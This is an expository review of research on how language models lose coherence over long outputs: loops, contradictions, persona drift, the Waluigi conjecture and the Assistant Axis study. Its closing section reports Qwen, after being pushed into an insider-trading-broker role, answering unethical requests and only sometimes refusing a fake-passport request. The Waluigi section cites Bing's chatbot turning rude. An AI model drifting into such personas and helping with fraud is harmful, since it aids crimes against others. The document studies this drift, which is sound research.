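Instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy, and on list questions it leads to fewer repeated items and more invented ones. Many chat models are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Li, Shi and colleagues compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with their RLHF versions and found that the RLHF versions were worse at predicting text. They proposed that these versions stay coherent over long answers by planning around stretches of text that they use again and again.

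### Worse prediction of ordinary documents

The researchers measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the conversations, which resemble the RLHF models' training data. They still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection, so the decline is hard to reverse.

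Sharper probabilities could explain part of this result, since lowering the temperature also raises log loss on human text. But a change of temperature leaves the order of the candidate words unchanged. The researchers therefore tested the order by itself, on passages that end in a word to be guessed. They counted how many wrong words Llama 2 ranked above the right one:

| Llama 2 version | Final word correct (%) | Average wrong guesses |
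|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 68.4 | 7.6 |
| 7B, RLHF | 56.7 | 10.0 |
| 70B, base | 67.6 | 6.2 |
| 70B, RLHF | 66.5 | 8.6 |

RLHF therefore does more than lower the temperature, although the larger model lost only about one point of accuracy.

The RLHF models were also confident only when continuing their own output, where the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, that average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own output. On human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

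### Anchor spans

To look for a plan, Li, Shi and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of 80 questions, such as how to be more productive when working from home. They used top-p at 0.9 for the RLHF models and 0.7 for the base models, which gave the two sets a similar variety of short phrases. They then searched for anchor spans, which are stretches of text that many answers to the same question share:

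1. MAFFT, a program that biologists use to compare DNA sequences, lines up the 100 answers. It inserts gaps so that matching text falls at the same position.
2. A stretch of at least 30 characters becomes a candidate if at least 20 of the 100 answers have it at the same position.
3. The researchers pick the candidate that occurs in the most answers, recount the rest so that overlapping stretches don't count twice, and repeat until they have up to six.

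Suppose one answer reads "Set up a dedicated workspace at home, ideally with a door. Take regular breaks during the day." Another gives the same two pieces of advice with a sentence about phones between them. When the answers are aligned with each other, "Set up a dedicated workspace at home" and "Take regular breaks during the day" each line up across both. If 18 more answers have these phrases in the same aligned positions, both phrases can become anchor spans.

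Llama 2 70B with RLHF produced several anchor spans per question, in the same order across answers, while the base model produced none in the examples shown. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 per cent of the RLHF answers to a question, nearly twice the share for the base model. About a quarter of the RLHF answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and end, so answers that had diverged in the middle tended to become similar again.

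The researchers argue that such spans make long answers possible. One odd token can take a base model off course, but a model that is almost certain to reach a particular sentence later can write text that leads up to it. In their view, a model that acts towards a goal has to make its own future predictable, which conflicts with predicting the full variety of human documents.

This evidence for planning is indirect. The researchers predicted upcoming tokens more accurately from an RLHF model's activations than from a base model's, but they note that the text of RLHF models is easier to predict anyway. The prompts were also questions for an assistant, which a base model may continue with an answer, more questions or a forum page, and this variety alone reduces overlap between samples. The shared sentences could also be stock phrases. Blocking the anchor spans during generation would show whether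 the rest of the answer depends on them.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models receive further training to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Charilaos Pipis, Shivam Garg and colleagues examined nine of them in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They used 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as a loop if it contained the same sequence of 30 items (a 30-gram) at least 20 times.

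| Model | Answers with a loop at temperature 0 (%) |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54 |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10 |
| QwQ 32B | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45 |

Loops became less common as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher temperatures. Within each family, larger models looped less. Most models looped more on harder problems. The two Phi-4 models were the exception, because they often found the answer and then repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

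Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 looped far less than the reasoning models built from them, though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct did loop. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was trained with a little more reinforcement learning than Phi-4-reasoning, which had almost no effect on how much it looped.

Both OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ's chains of thought. A perfect copy of QwQ would loop as rarely as QwQ does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the students' loops to errors in learning. This comparison uses only one teacher, and the students are much smaller than it. But size alone can't explain the results, because R1-Distill-Qwen 32B has as many parameters as QwQ and looped nine times as often.

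The researchers also cut off an answer from the small OpenThinker3 student where its final loop began. Under greedy decoding, the student looped again in all five continuations from that point. QwQ continued the same text five times without looping, and sometimes reached the right answer. When each model produced 50 continuations at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ's contained a key step towards the solution, compared with 1 of the student's.

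### Learning errors in a star-shaped graph

Pipis and colleagues explain such loops by how a model divides probability between a hard step and an easy one. Suppose that, in the teacher's text, a proof moves forward with probability 1 − p and goes back to restate something with probability p. There are n possible ways forward, each right in a different context, and the student can't tell the contexts apart. It gets the lowest log loss by giving each way forward its overall frequency:

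$$P(\text{each way forward})=\frac{1-p}{n},\qquad P(\text{restating})=p.$$

If the restatement has probability p = 0.3 and there are n = 5 ways forward, each way forward gets 0.14, so greedy decoding picks the restatement. The teacher would have moved forward with probability 0.7. The researchers call the student's behaviour risk aversion. With only two ways forward, each would get 0.35, and greedy decoding would move forward.

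Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, not a whole step. If several ways forward start with the same token, their probabilities add up at that token, so a restatement is less likely than the formula implies.

The researchers tested the idea on a task with known probabilities. A small transformer with about 85 million parameters received a graph, a start node and a goal. The start node led to a hub, and five branches ran from the hub to different end points, one of which was the goal. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

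Choosing a branch at the hub is hard because the model must work out which one ends at the goal. Every other node has only one way forward, which the model can copy from its prompt. As predicted, the trained model split its probability almost evenly among the branches. Under greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the hub, then followed an arbitrary branch. With shorter branches, the model learned the right choice and looped very little.

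A higher temperature reduced the loops but didn't teach the model which branch to take. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 105.5 steps, compared with 24.8 for a perfect learner. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so the extra steps come from errors in those probabilities. The small OpenThinker3 models likewise wrote longer answers than QwQ at high temperatures, even though few of those answers looped. The researchers therefore regard temperature as a stopgap and recommend changes to training, such as adding hints where the student model predicts the teacher's text poorly.

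Loops also appeared in another version with nothing hard to learn, where the training walks took all five branches equally often and returned to the start from a wrong end point. The model gave the branches nearly equal probabilities, but the most probable branch on one visit to the hub was still the most probable on the next visit 96.7 per cent of the time, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same branch. The errors were smaller in this version, and walks at temperature 1 averaged 44.7 steps instead of 27.7.

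Neither mechanism requires errors to accumulate during generation. Pipis and colleagues say accumulated errors may still make loops worse in real models, where text also becomes more probable each time it is repeated.

### Base, tuned and reasoning models on the same problems

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested all three kinds of model on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some ask for hundreds of decimal places of a square root, others for the solution of a long logic puzzle. The researchers counted repeated digits and repeated statements separately. These rates are for a temperature of 0.6 with truncation and a mild repetition penalty:

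| Model | Training | Repeated digits (%) | Repeated statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Base | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 20.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Reasoning | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction tuning | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Reasoning | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Base | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Instruction tuning | 25.0 | 0.0 |

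Post-training did little to prevent loops of digits, and Gemma's rate nearly doubled. Repeated statements were rare in the base models and even rarer after instruction tuning, but became much more common after reasoning training. This fits the account of Pipis and colleagues. Chains of thought often contain repeated checks and restatements, so a student model can learn more cyclic steps from them than from ordinary answers.

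Duan and colleagues report no clear link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, which seems to contradict the AIME results. This may be because the two kinds of loop changed in opposite directions as size increased. Between the Qwen3 reasoning models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, repeated statements fell from 10.4 to 4.3 per cent while repeated digits rose from 18.9 to 26.4 per cent, so the total hardly changed. Duan and colleagues also used a repetition penalty, which may have affected the rates, and Pipis and colleagues didn't.

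In the statement loops, the text often repeated the same ideas in different words before any sentence recurred word for word. The network's activations for these differently worded sentences fell into the same few groups. A detector based on the activations gave a warning before 64 to 76 per cent of the loops, on average at least 1,300 tokens ahead, but it also gave false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of the answers without a loop. Chains of thought can thus stop making progress well before a count of repeated phrases would show it.

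### Stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words

Loops are easy to count, but a long text can also fail by contradicting itself. ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in Stories*, measures this with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini model searches each story for pairs of passages that can't both be true and quotes them as evidence. The researchers tested 21 systems, including these:

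| System | Average length (words) | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6,237 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 5,424 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 | 0.38 |

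The systems failed more often on length. Only three of the 21 systems averaged between 8,000 and 10,000 words, and most of the others fell far short. GPT-4o had as few contradictions per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long. *WritingBench* (2025) also found that most models stop at around 3,000 tokens, and that smaller models are more likely to become repetitive.

Size made no visible difference between the two Qwen3 models in the table. Training on long texts may matter more. *LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that quality falls as texts get longer, but a small model trained well on long texts did about as well as larger ones.

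The number of contradictions in ConStory-Bench grew roughly in proportion to length. Compounding errors would have made it grow faster, so these stories show no sign of them. However, the automatic check found only 55 per cent of 1,000 planted contradictions in a trial, while two professional writers found 17 per cent. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that an automatic judge misses many more in stories of 50,000 or 100,000 words, because it can't list them all. That study therefore has the judge list errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking that passage against the whole story.

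The average contradiction also came before the halfway point for all seven types that the researchers analysed by position. Later parts of a story have more established facts to contradict, so either the models became more consistent as they went on or the check missed more of the later errors.

Average entropy in two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models was 12 and 19 per cent higher in contradictory passages than in the whole text. This suggests the models were more uncertain where they contradicted themselves, as Cao and colleagues' account of derailment predicts. But invented details may be harder to predict than other text, whether or not they contradict anything.

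### Repair or a narrower range

These results could mean either that post-training repairs the base model's instability, so that errors no longer make a text lose coherence, or that it confines the model to a narrower range of text in which the instability rarely appears.

The best evidence for repair is that some post-trained models write very long texts with few detected faults. GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words, more than ten times as long as the samples in which Cao and colleagues saw entropy rise. A model has far more freedom in inventing a story than in answering a question about productivity, so stock sentences seem unlikely to explain all of GPT-5's consistency. QwQ also recovered from its student's loop, but it was compared with a smaller reasoning model, not with its own base model.

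Several findings suggest that post-training narrows the range of likely next words. RLHF models were confident on their own text but not on human text, and they ranked possible next words less accurately than base models did. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of next tokens in base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a later account of the same work, concludes that post-training concentrates probability early in the output and that a chain of thought extends this concentration to later positions.

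The instability also returned when models worked outside their usual range. Loops of digits were about as common after post-training as before it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that the share of an instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B's answers that never ended rose from 0.3 per cent with prompts of 32,000 tokens to 37 per cent with 200,000. A small model might fail at that length for other reasons, but the rate should have risen less if post-training had fixed the instability in general.

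For the Llama 2 generation, the evidence favours a narrower range. For the strongest recent models, the evidence is inconclusive, because ConStory-Bench included no base models and outsiders can't examine the base versions of GPT-5 or Claude. RLHF reduces fidelity to human text in either case, since it makes the model worse at predicting that text.

To test whether post-training repairs the loss of coherence or only narrows the range of text a model produces, researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the same damaged text, such as a base-model rollout that has started to lose coherence. If post-training repairs the problem, the post-trained model should return to coherent text whatever the subject and style. If it only narrows the range, the model should recover when it can turn the text into an assistant's answer, but fail when it has to continue the document as it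 stands.

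## Characters and narrators in long base-model texts

Post-training gives a chat model a default character to write as, the assistant, but a base model has none. A narrator or speaker in a base model's text lasts only as long as the preceding text makes that voice the most likely one to continue.

### Evidence about who is writing

We can treat the model's predictions as a mixture of the predictions of many possible writers. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which Cleo Nardo published on a forum in 2023, describes this view in detail. Each writer $w$ starts with a weight $\pi_w$ that comes from training. After a text $x$, the mixture is

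$$P(\text{next}\mid x)=\sum_w P(w\mid x)\,P_w(\text{next}\mid x),\qquad P(w\mid x)\propto\pi_w\,P_w(x).$$

The formula on the right is Bayes' rule. It gives a writer more weight when the text contains words that writer was likely to use. A "writer" can be anything that puts text on the internet, such as a novelist, a forum or a spam program. The post says that actual models follow the rule only roughly.

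A voice persists because each sentence in that voice makes another more likely. For example, a sentence about a grandfather's lighthouse might be equally likely to open a memoir or a hotel brochure. If the next sentence, about learning to read the weather, is 20 times as likely in the memoir as in the brochure, the probability that the text is a memoir rises to about 95 per cent. The following sentence will then probably sound like a memoir too, which adds more evidence.

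If the model follows Bayes' rule exactly, sampling from the mixture of writers one token at a time is equivalent to picking one writer at random at the start and letting that writer write the whole text. The characters can still change, because writers give them secrets and changes of heart.

A description of a character is also only evidence of how the character will behave. The post argues that a prompt describing Alice as smart and honest improves her answers, because people described that way in texts tend to answer correctly. A prompt that gives Jane an IQ of 9,000 makes her answers worse, because such descriptions come from bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't solve the problem, since a fictional narrator could also write that.

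Even one sentence can help identify a character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters. The researchers then asked the model, again in character, whether it had written a given summary. For every character's summaries, the model was most likely to answer "Me" when playing that character, with an average probability of 0.78.

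### Four kinds of change

Readers may feel that a character has broken down in several situations that have different causes.

In gradual drift, the voice changes a little on every page. A gruff lighthouse keeper can become chatty over fifty pages without any single line seeming out of place. Once his early lines have left the context window, the model has only the recent ones to continue from.

A character can change suddenly in a single sentence. For example, a devoted lighthouse keeper writes that he put out the lamp on the night of the wreck, and from then on he is a murderer. Novelists also write such reversals, so a single case doesn't show that the model is failing to maintain the character.

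Base models can confuse the speakers in a long dialogue. For example, after several pages of argument between a keeper and his sister, the sister may defend his opinions or answer her own question. The text still contains both voices but gives some lines to the wrong person.

A new document can also begin after a plausible ending, as when a memoir reaches its last line and a recipe follows. Some models similarly start a new list when they finish the old one. The memoir's narrator hasn't changed, because that text is over, so counting these cases as character changes makes characters look less stable than they are. The break can also come in the middle of a story. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a blog post, describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to write cheerful text and that steered every text towards a wedding party. It once did this by inserting a section break and starting a new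 chapter at a wedding.

### A loop that turned into an essay on GPT-2

The same post describes a case in which a loop seems to have changed who was likely to be writing the text. The pseudonymous researcher Janus was using GPT-3 to generate documentation for Loom, a tool for writing with language models. The output introduced what "the computer" had written next, repeated the word "and" six times, and continued with "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model."

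The post attributes this to GPT-3's training data, which included web pages about GPT-2. Many of the endlessly repeated sentences in that data were quoted samples of GPT-2's output, so a loop is evidence that the document is about a language model.

To illustrate how strong this evidence could be with invented numbers, suppose that 1 document in 10,000 discusses machine-written text, and that such a loop appears in 2 per cent of those documents and 1 in 100,000 of all others. Finding the loop then multiplies the odds that a document is about machine-written text by 2,000, which raises the probability from 0.01 per cent to 17 per cent.

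The actual example is less clear because the text was already about an AI writing tool, so language models were a likely subject even without a loop. The sentence about GPT-2 may also be the start of a new document. The post says such endings sometimes happen but doesn't say how often.

Factual mistakes can have the same effect. In a story set in Victorian times, GPT-3 might have a character take out a mobile phone. A human author who wrote that would probably be writing science fiction, a dream or a simulation, so the characters start to discuss the inconsistencies in their world. By contrast, in an example from ConStory-Bench, the story benchmark by Li and colleagues, Lady Emily takes out an iPhone in nineteenth-century London, posts on Instagram about the weather and puts the phone back in her purse.

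The longest example in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* is a Harry Potter story in which the characters discuss magical books that contain many possible stories. Janus used Loom to choose among several continuations at each point, then picked a favourite result, and the blogger quoted the best parts of it. Because of this selection, the example can't show how often characters come this close to describing a language model.

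### Traces of the machine in its own text

Some defenders of the simulator picture have concluded more generally that almost any prompt is compatible with a language model having written the text, and that this hypothesis fits especially well when a model did write it. As long as a model imitates people imperfectly, its output contains evidence of its origin, and this evidence builds up as the text gets longer.

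Each token gives evidence that a machine wrote the text, and the average amount per token is the KL divergence of the model's text from human text. At 0.01 bits per token, 2,000 tokens provide 20 bits, enough to turn odds of one in a million into about even odds. How the model then continues depends on which machine seems to have written the text. If it looks like GPT-2 output, the best prediction is more text of that quality, so a better model would write worse than it could.

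This argument assumes that a network can recognise flaws that it can't avoid producing. Otherwise it could use the same information to correct its next-token probabilities, and no recognisable traces would remain. The earlier example of the cryptographic hash shows that flaws can be easier to recognise than to avoid, because it is easy to check whether a text matches a given hash but practically impossible to find one that does.

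Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared German texts by people with texts by AI systems, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, separated the two groups well. So did classifiers that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases, so the two groups differed in their wording. But when Laubrock asked the models directly, their answers didn't separate the groups, and often rated the human texts as more AI-like.

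The strongest chat models did little better at labelling their own writing. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German chat messages and later judged who had written them. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7 per cent of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude at most 14 per cent. Claude's confidence ratings were more accurate than its labels. They ranked AI messages above human ones with a score between 0.69 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of Claude's failure was therefore a bias towards answering "human".

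These results make it plausible that a base model's activations contain evidence of machine authorship. They don't show that this evidence affects how the model continues a text. The AI texts also came from other systems, not from the base models themselves.

### The Waluigi conjecture

Nardo's conjecture is about characters who turn into their opposites. It is named after Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games, and his rival Waluigi. If a prompt shows Bob swearing that he hates croissants, he could be what Nardo calls a luigi, who really hates them, or a waluigi, who secretly loves them but lives under a regime that forbids them.

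The post gives three reasons to expect a waluigi. Rules usually appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Once a long description has specified a character, specifying the opposite character takes very little extra information. And stories often set a hero against an antagonist with opposite traits.

The conjecture is strongest as a claim about evidence. Suppose that the waluigi praises croissants in 1 line out of 100 and the luigi never does. One such line rules out the luigi permanently, but no line can rule out the waluigi, because he also says everything the luigi would say. Even a hundred lines without such praise would lower the waluigi's probability only from 50 to 27 per cent. Nardo concludes that waluigis are "attractor states". On this view, a character can turn into a waluigi but not turn back, so a long enough conversation will end with one.

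As evidence, the post cites conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. In these, the chatbot changed from polite to rude, and Nardo never saw it change back.

### Why exact inference gives no drift on average

Critics of the conjecture test the argument with a simpler pair of writers, one that writes random bits and one that writes only zeros. Both are equally likely at the start. The random writer corresponds to the waluigi, because a single 1 proves that it is the one writing, while no number of zeros can rule it out.

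The model gives the first 0 a probability of 0.75, which is the average of 0.5 and 1. After a 0, the weight of the zeros-only writer rises to 2/3. After a 1, it falls to 0. The average is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 1/2, exactly where it started. The same holds after any number of bits:

| Bits written | Chance that all are zeros | Weight of the zeros-only writer if they are | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
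| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.800 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 0.970 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

Half of all texts never contain a 1, however long they get. Each zero is evidence for the zeros-only writer, so the chance of a 1 keeps falling. This contradicts the conjecture's assumption that the chance of a revelation stays significant at every step.

The proof works for any writers. If a writer has weight $a$ and gives the next token $x$ the probability $P_w(x)$, the average weight after that token is

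$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{a\,P_w(x)}{P(x)}=a\sum_x P_w(x)=a.$$

A faithful model will therefore turn characters into their opposites as often as the writers it learned from do. The first half of Nardo's argument still holds. If a prompt full of strict rules suggests a story about rebellion, a rebel character has a high weight from the start, and many of the resulting texts will contain one.

Long texts will also show more reversals than short ones, even though the average weights don't change, because a waluigi needs time to reveal himself. Suppose Bob has even odds of being a waluigi, and a waluigi reveals himself in one line in 100 and never turns back. Bob will then have praised croissants in 5 per cent of texts by line 10, 32 per cent by line 100 and nearly 50 per cent by line 500. The Bing conversations therefore fit exact inference as well as they fit the conjecture. They are also poor evidence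 about base models, because Bing's chatbot was a post-trained system and people tend to publish the most alarming conversations.

### What could restore the drift

A limited context window can make a revelation inevitable. Suppose the window holds only the last ten bits. After ten zeros, the weight of the random writer is 1 in 1,025, and further zeros can't reduce it. Each further step has a 1 in 2,050 chance of producing a 1, so a 1 will eventually appear.

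Whether the change is permanent depends on what the revealed writer does next. If it writes only 1s, the text can never return to zeros. If it continues with random bits, it will eventually write ten zeros in a row, which leaves no 1 in the window, and the text goes back to long runs of zeros. On average, this takes about as long as the first change did. In Bob's case, a window of 200 lines would leave the waluigi with a weight of 12 per cent, and Bob would turn about once in 850 lines, or less often with a longer window.

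Temperature also changes the average weight of each writer. At a temperature of 0.5, the first bit is 0 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75, and the average weight of the zeros-only writer rises from 0.5 to 0.6. At a temperature of 2, that weight falls to 0.42. A low temperature therefore favours the more predictable writer. In Bob's case, the luigi is usually more predictable, so a low temperature should make a reversal less likely. It would favour the waluigi only where a confession is the most probable next line, as it might be near the end of a thriller.

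Errors in the model can cause drift in any direction, even if they barely affect log loss. If a model gives every line an extra 1 in 2,000 chance of praising croissants, however loyal Bob has been, 39 per cent of its texts will contain such an error within the first 1,000 lines. The error then becomes part of the evidence about Bob that the model uses to predict later lines.

Laubrock measured one such error by telling models in the prompt that either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts in the study came from an AI. Raising the figure from 20 to 80 per cent should increase an ideal judge's log-odds of answering "AI" by 2.77 (in natural-logarithm units) for every text. Base models shifted by less, and most post-trained models by more.

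The argument about traces of the machine also depends on inference being inexact. If inference were exact, the hypothesis that a machine wrote the text could not become more probable on average either.

### A test with coin flips

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether a model's predictions stay the same on average as it continues its own text, which statisticians call the martingale property. They gave each model the results of 50 flips of a biased coin and had it continue the sequence many times. The model's made-up flips contain no new information about the coin, so the expected share of heads should stay constant. After 15 heads in 50 flips, for example, the researchers' Bayesian reference model gives a 31 per cent chance of heads both on the next flip and 100 flips later.

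Most models stayed within the reference model's range over 25 generated flips but left it more often over 100. The largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have done best because the two later models were instruction-tuned. In a harder test, which used numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted within 50 steps.

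Drift could be worse in ordinary long rollouts. Falck and colleagues kept the sequences short because longer ones had often gone wrong in early trials, and they made the tests robust to such failures by, for example, removing outliers. However, the order of events matters in a story, unlike the order of coin flips. The test supports the view that inference is roughly right over short stretches and less reliable over long ones, but it can't show which way a character would drift.

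### Speakers in simulated meetings

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, measured whether simulated speakers remain recognisable over a long conversation. They turned public recordings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand into transcripts that name the speaker of every utterance. They used three large models to simulate new meetings. In one version, the models had only a prompt with a description of the speaker, sample utterances and the meeting's topics. In the other, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on the transcripts.

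To score the results, they trained a classifier on real utterances to identify who was speaking. They applied it to the simulated utterances and compared the first tenth of each meeting with the last tenth. These are the results for transcripts without extra labels for the purpose of each utterance:

| Model | Method | Attributed to the right speaker (%) | Change from first to last tenth (points) |
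|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt only | 16 | −18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Fine-tuned | 23 | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt only | 20 | −4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Fine-tuned | 28 | −9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Prompt only | 15 | −10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Fine-tuned | 31 | +10 |

The speakers were hard to tell apart from the beginning. The classifier chose among six to eight people, so random guessing would be right 13 to 17 per cent of the time, and it did little better than that on text from models given only a prompt. For most speakers, it recognised 48 to 82 per cent of their real utterances.

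Fine-tuning made the speakers more distinct but didn't always make them more stable. Across all 18 comparisons, including those with labels, it reduced the average size of the change from 12.8 to 8.0 points and brought the change closer to zero in 12. The standard errors in the table's last column reach 13 points, so some of the differences could be noise. The fine-tuned Qwen speakers became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because later turns, which follow a long stretch of dialogue, look more like the training examples.

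Individual utterances were much more convincing than the speakers' identities. A second set of classifiers judged only whether an utterance could plausibly come from a given speaker, and accepted 51 to 58 per cent of utterances from the fine-tuned models in the table. When crowdworkers compared four-turn excerpts from real and simulated meetings, they identified the real one only 45.5 per cent of the time. Short excerpts can therefore look authentic even if the speakers have lost most of their distinguishing traits.

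These simulations differ from free rollouts of a base model. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-OSS. The program assigned the turns in a fixed order, so a model couldn't write under the wrong name or end the meeting and start another document. Each model could use only 1,024 tokens of the conversation and training examples, but its prompt always described the speaker. When the researchers removed that description from models without fine-tuning, the speakers became much harder to recognise, and the models often wrote generic summaries instead. This suggests that much of a speaker's stability came from the prompt rather than the earlier conversation.

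### Characters in long stories

ConStory-Bench gives separate figures for contradictions about characters, such as forgotten memories, impossible knowledge or skills that come and go. These were rare, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 making 0.017 per 10,000 words, compared with 0.224 contradictions in factual details. But the factual category also includes some failures to keep a character consistent, such as changes in name or appearance. A third category combines confusions of perspective with shifts in tone and style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.004 of these per 10,000 words, and Qwen3 32B had 0.068.

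The scores may undercount repeated failures. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, the benchmark's released code counts the types of contradiction in a story, not the individual contradictions, so a character who forgets her own past ten times would count once. A search for contradictions also handles gradual drift poorly, since no two passages need to conflict, as well as reversals that the plot explains.

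ConStory-Bench didn't test base models, and the evidence from base models writing freely, such as GPT-3's essay on GPT-2 and the Victorian phone, is anecdotal. These examples show that such changes can happen, but people chose to report them because they were striking. If a change has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in each continuation, someone who generates 200 and keeps the strangest has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one that contains it.

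## The assistant character in long conversations

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a chat assistant as a language model simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Developers train this character at length, so we might expect it to stay consistent for longer than a base model's lighthouse keeper, who exists only in the text of a memoir. The studies below show when the model stops simulating the Assistant and what replaces it, though none compares the two kinds of character directly.

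### Finding the assistant in a model's activations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant among all the characters that a model can play. They used three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they took these steps:

1. They told the model to play each of 275 roles, such as consultant, reviewer, ghost or hive, and had it answer 240 questions in that role. With five different prompts per role, this gave 1,200 answers.
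2. Another model judged whether each answer really played the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
3. They averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the remaining answers, which turned each role into one long list of numbers.
4. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers and subtracted the average of the roles from the result.

The difference is a direction in the space of activations, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis. A model's position on this axis is high when its activations resemble those of its ordinary answers and low when they resemble those of a typical role. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, without using the ordinary answers. The two directions were similar in all three models, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

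Part of this axis already exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions as they continued openings such as "My job is to". The base models then wrote more often as therapists and consultants, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. The researchers infer that post-training builds the assistant mainly from helpful human characters the base model has already learned, and later adds features such as being an AI.

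### Drift in conversations with simulated users

To see whether the assistant holds its position, the researchers had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each tested model in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussion of AI.

All three tested models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with code or writing. They moved far from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the models near their usual position. Messages in which the user disclosed emotional distress, or pressed the models to describe their own experience, moved them away from it.

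The researchers then tried to predict the model's position in each reply from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. Part of this result may only reflect differences between the domains in their data, such as coding questions and personal confessions. The result still suggests that the models moved steadily away partly because the users' messages became more intense, and not only because errors built up in the replies.

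The movement can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen's position fell sharply after it was prompted to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The position returned to its normal range when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. When the user then asked about a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. The Waluigi conjecture, that characters turn into their opposites and stay that way, would not predict this recovery.

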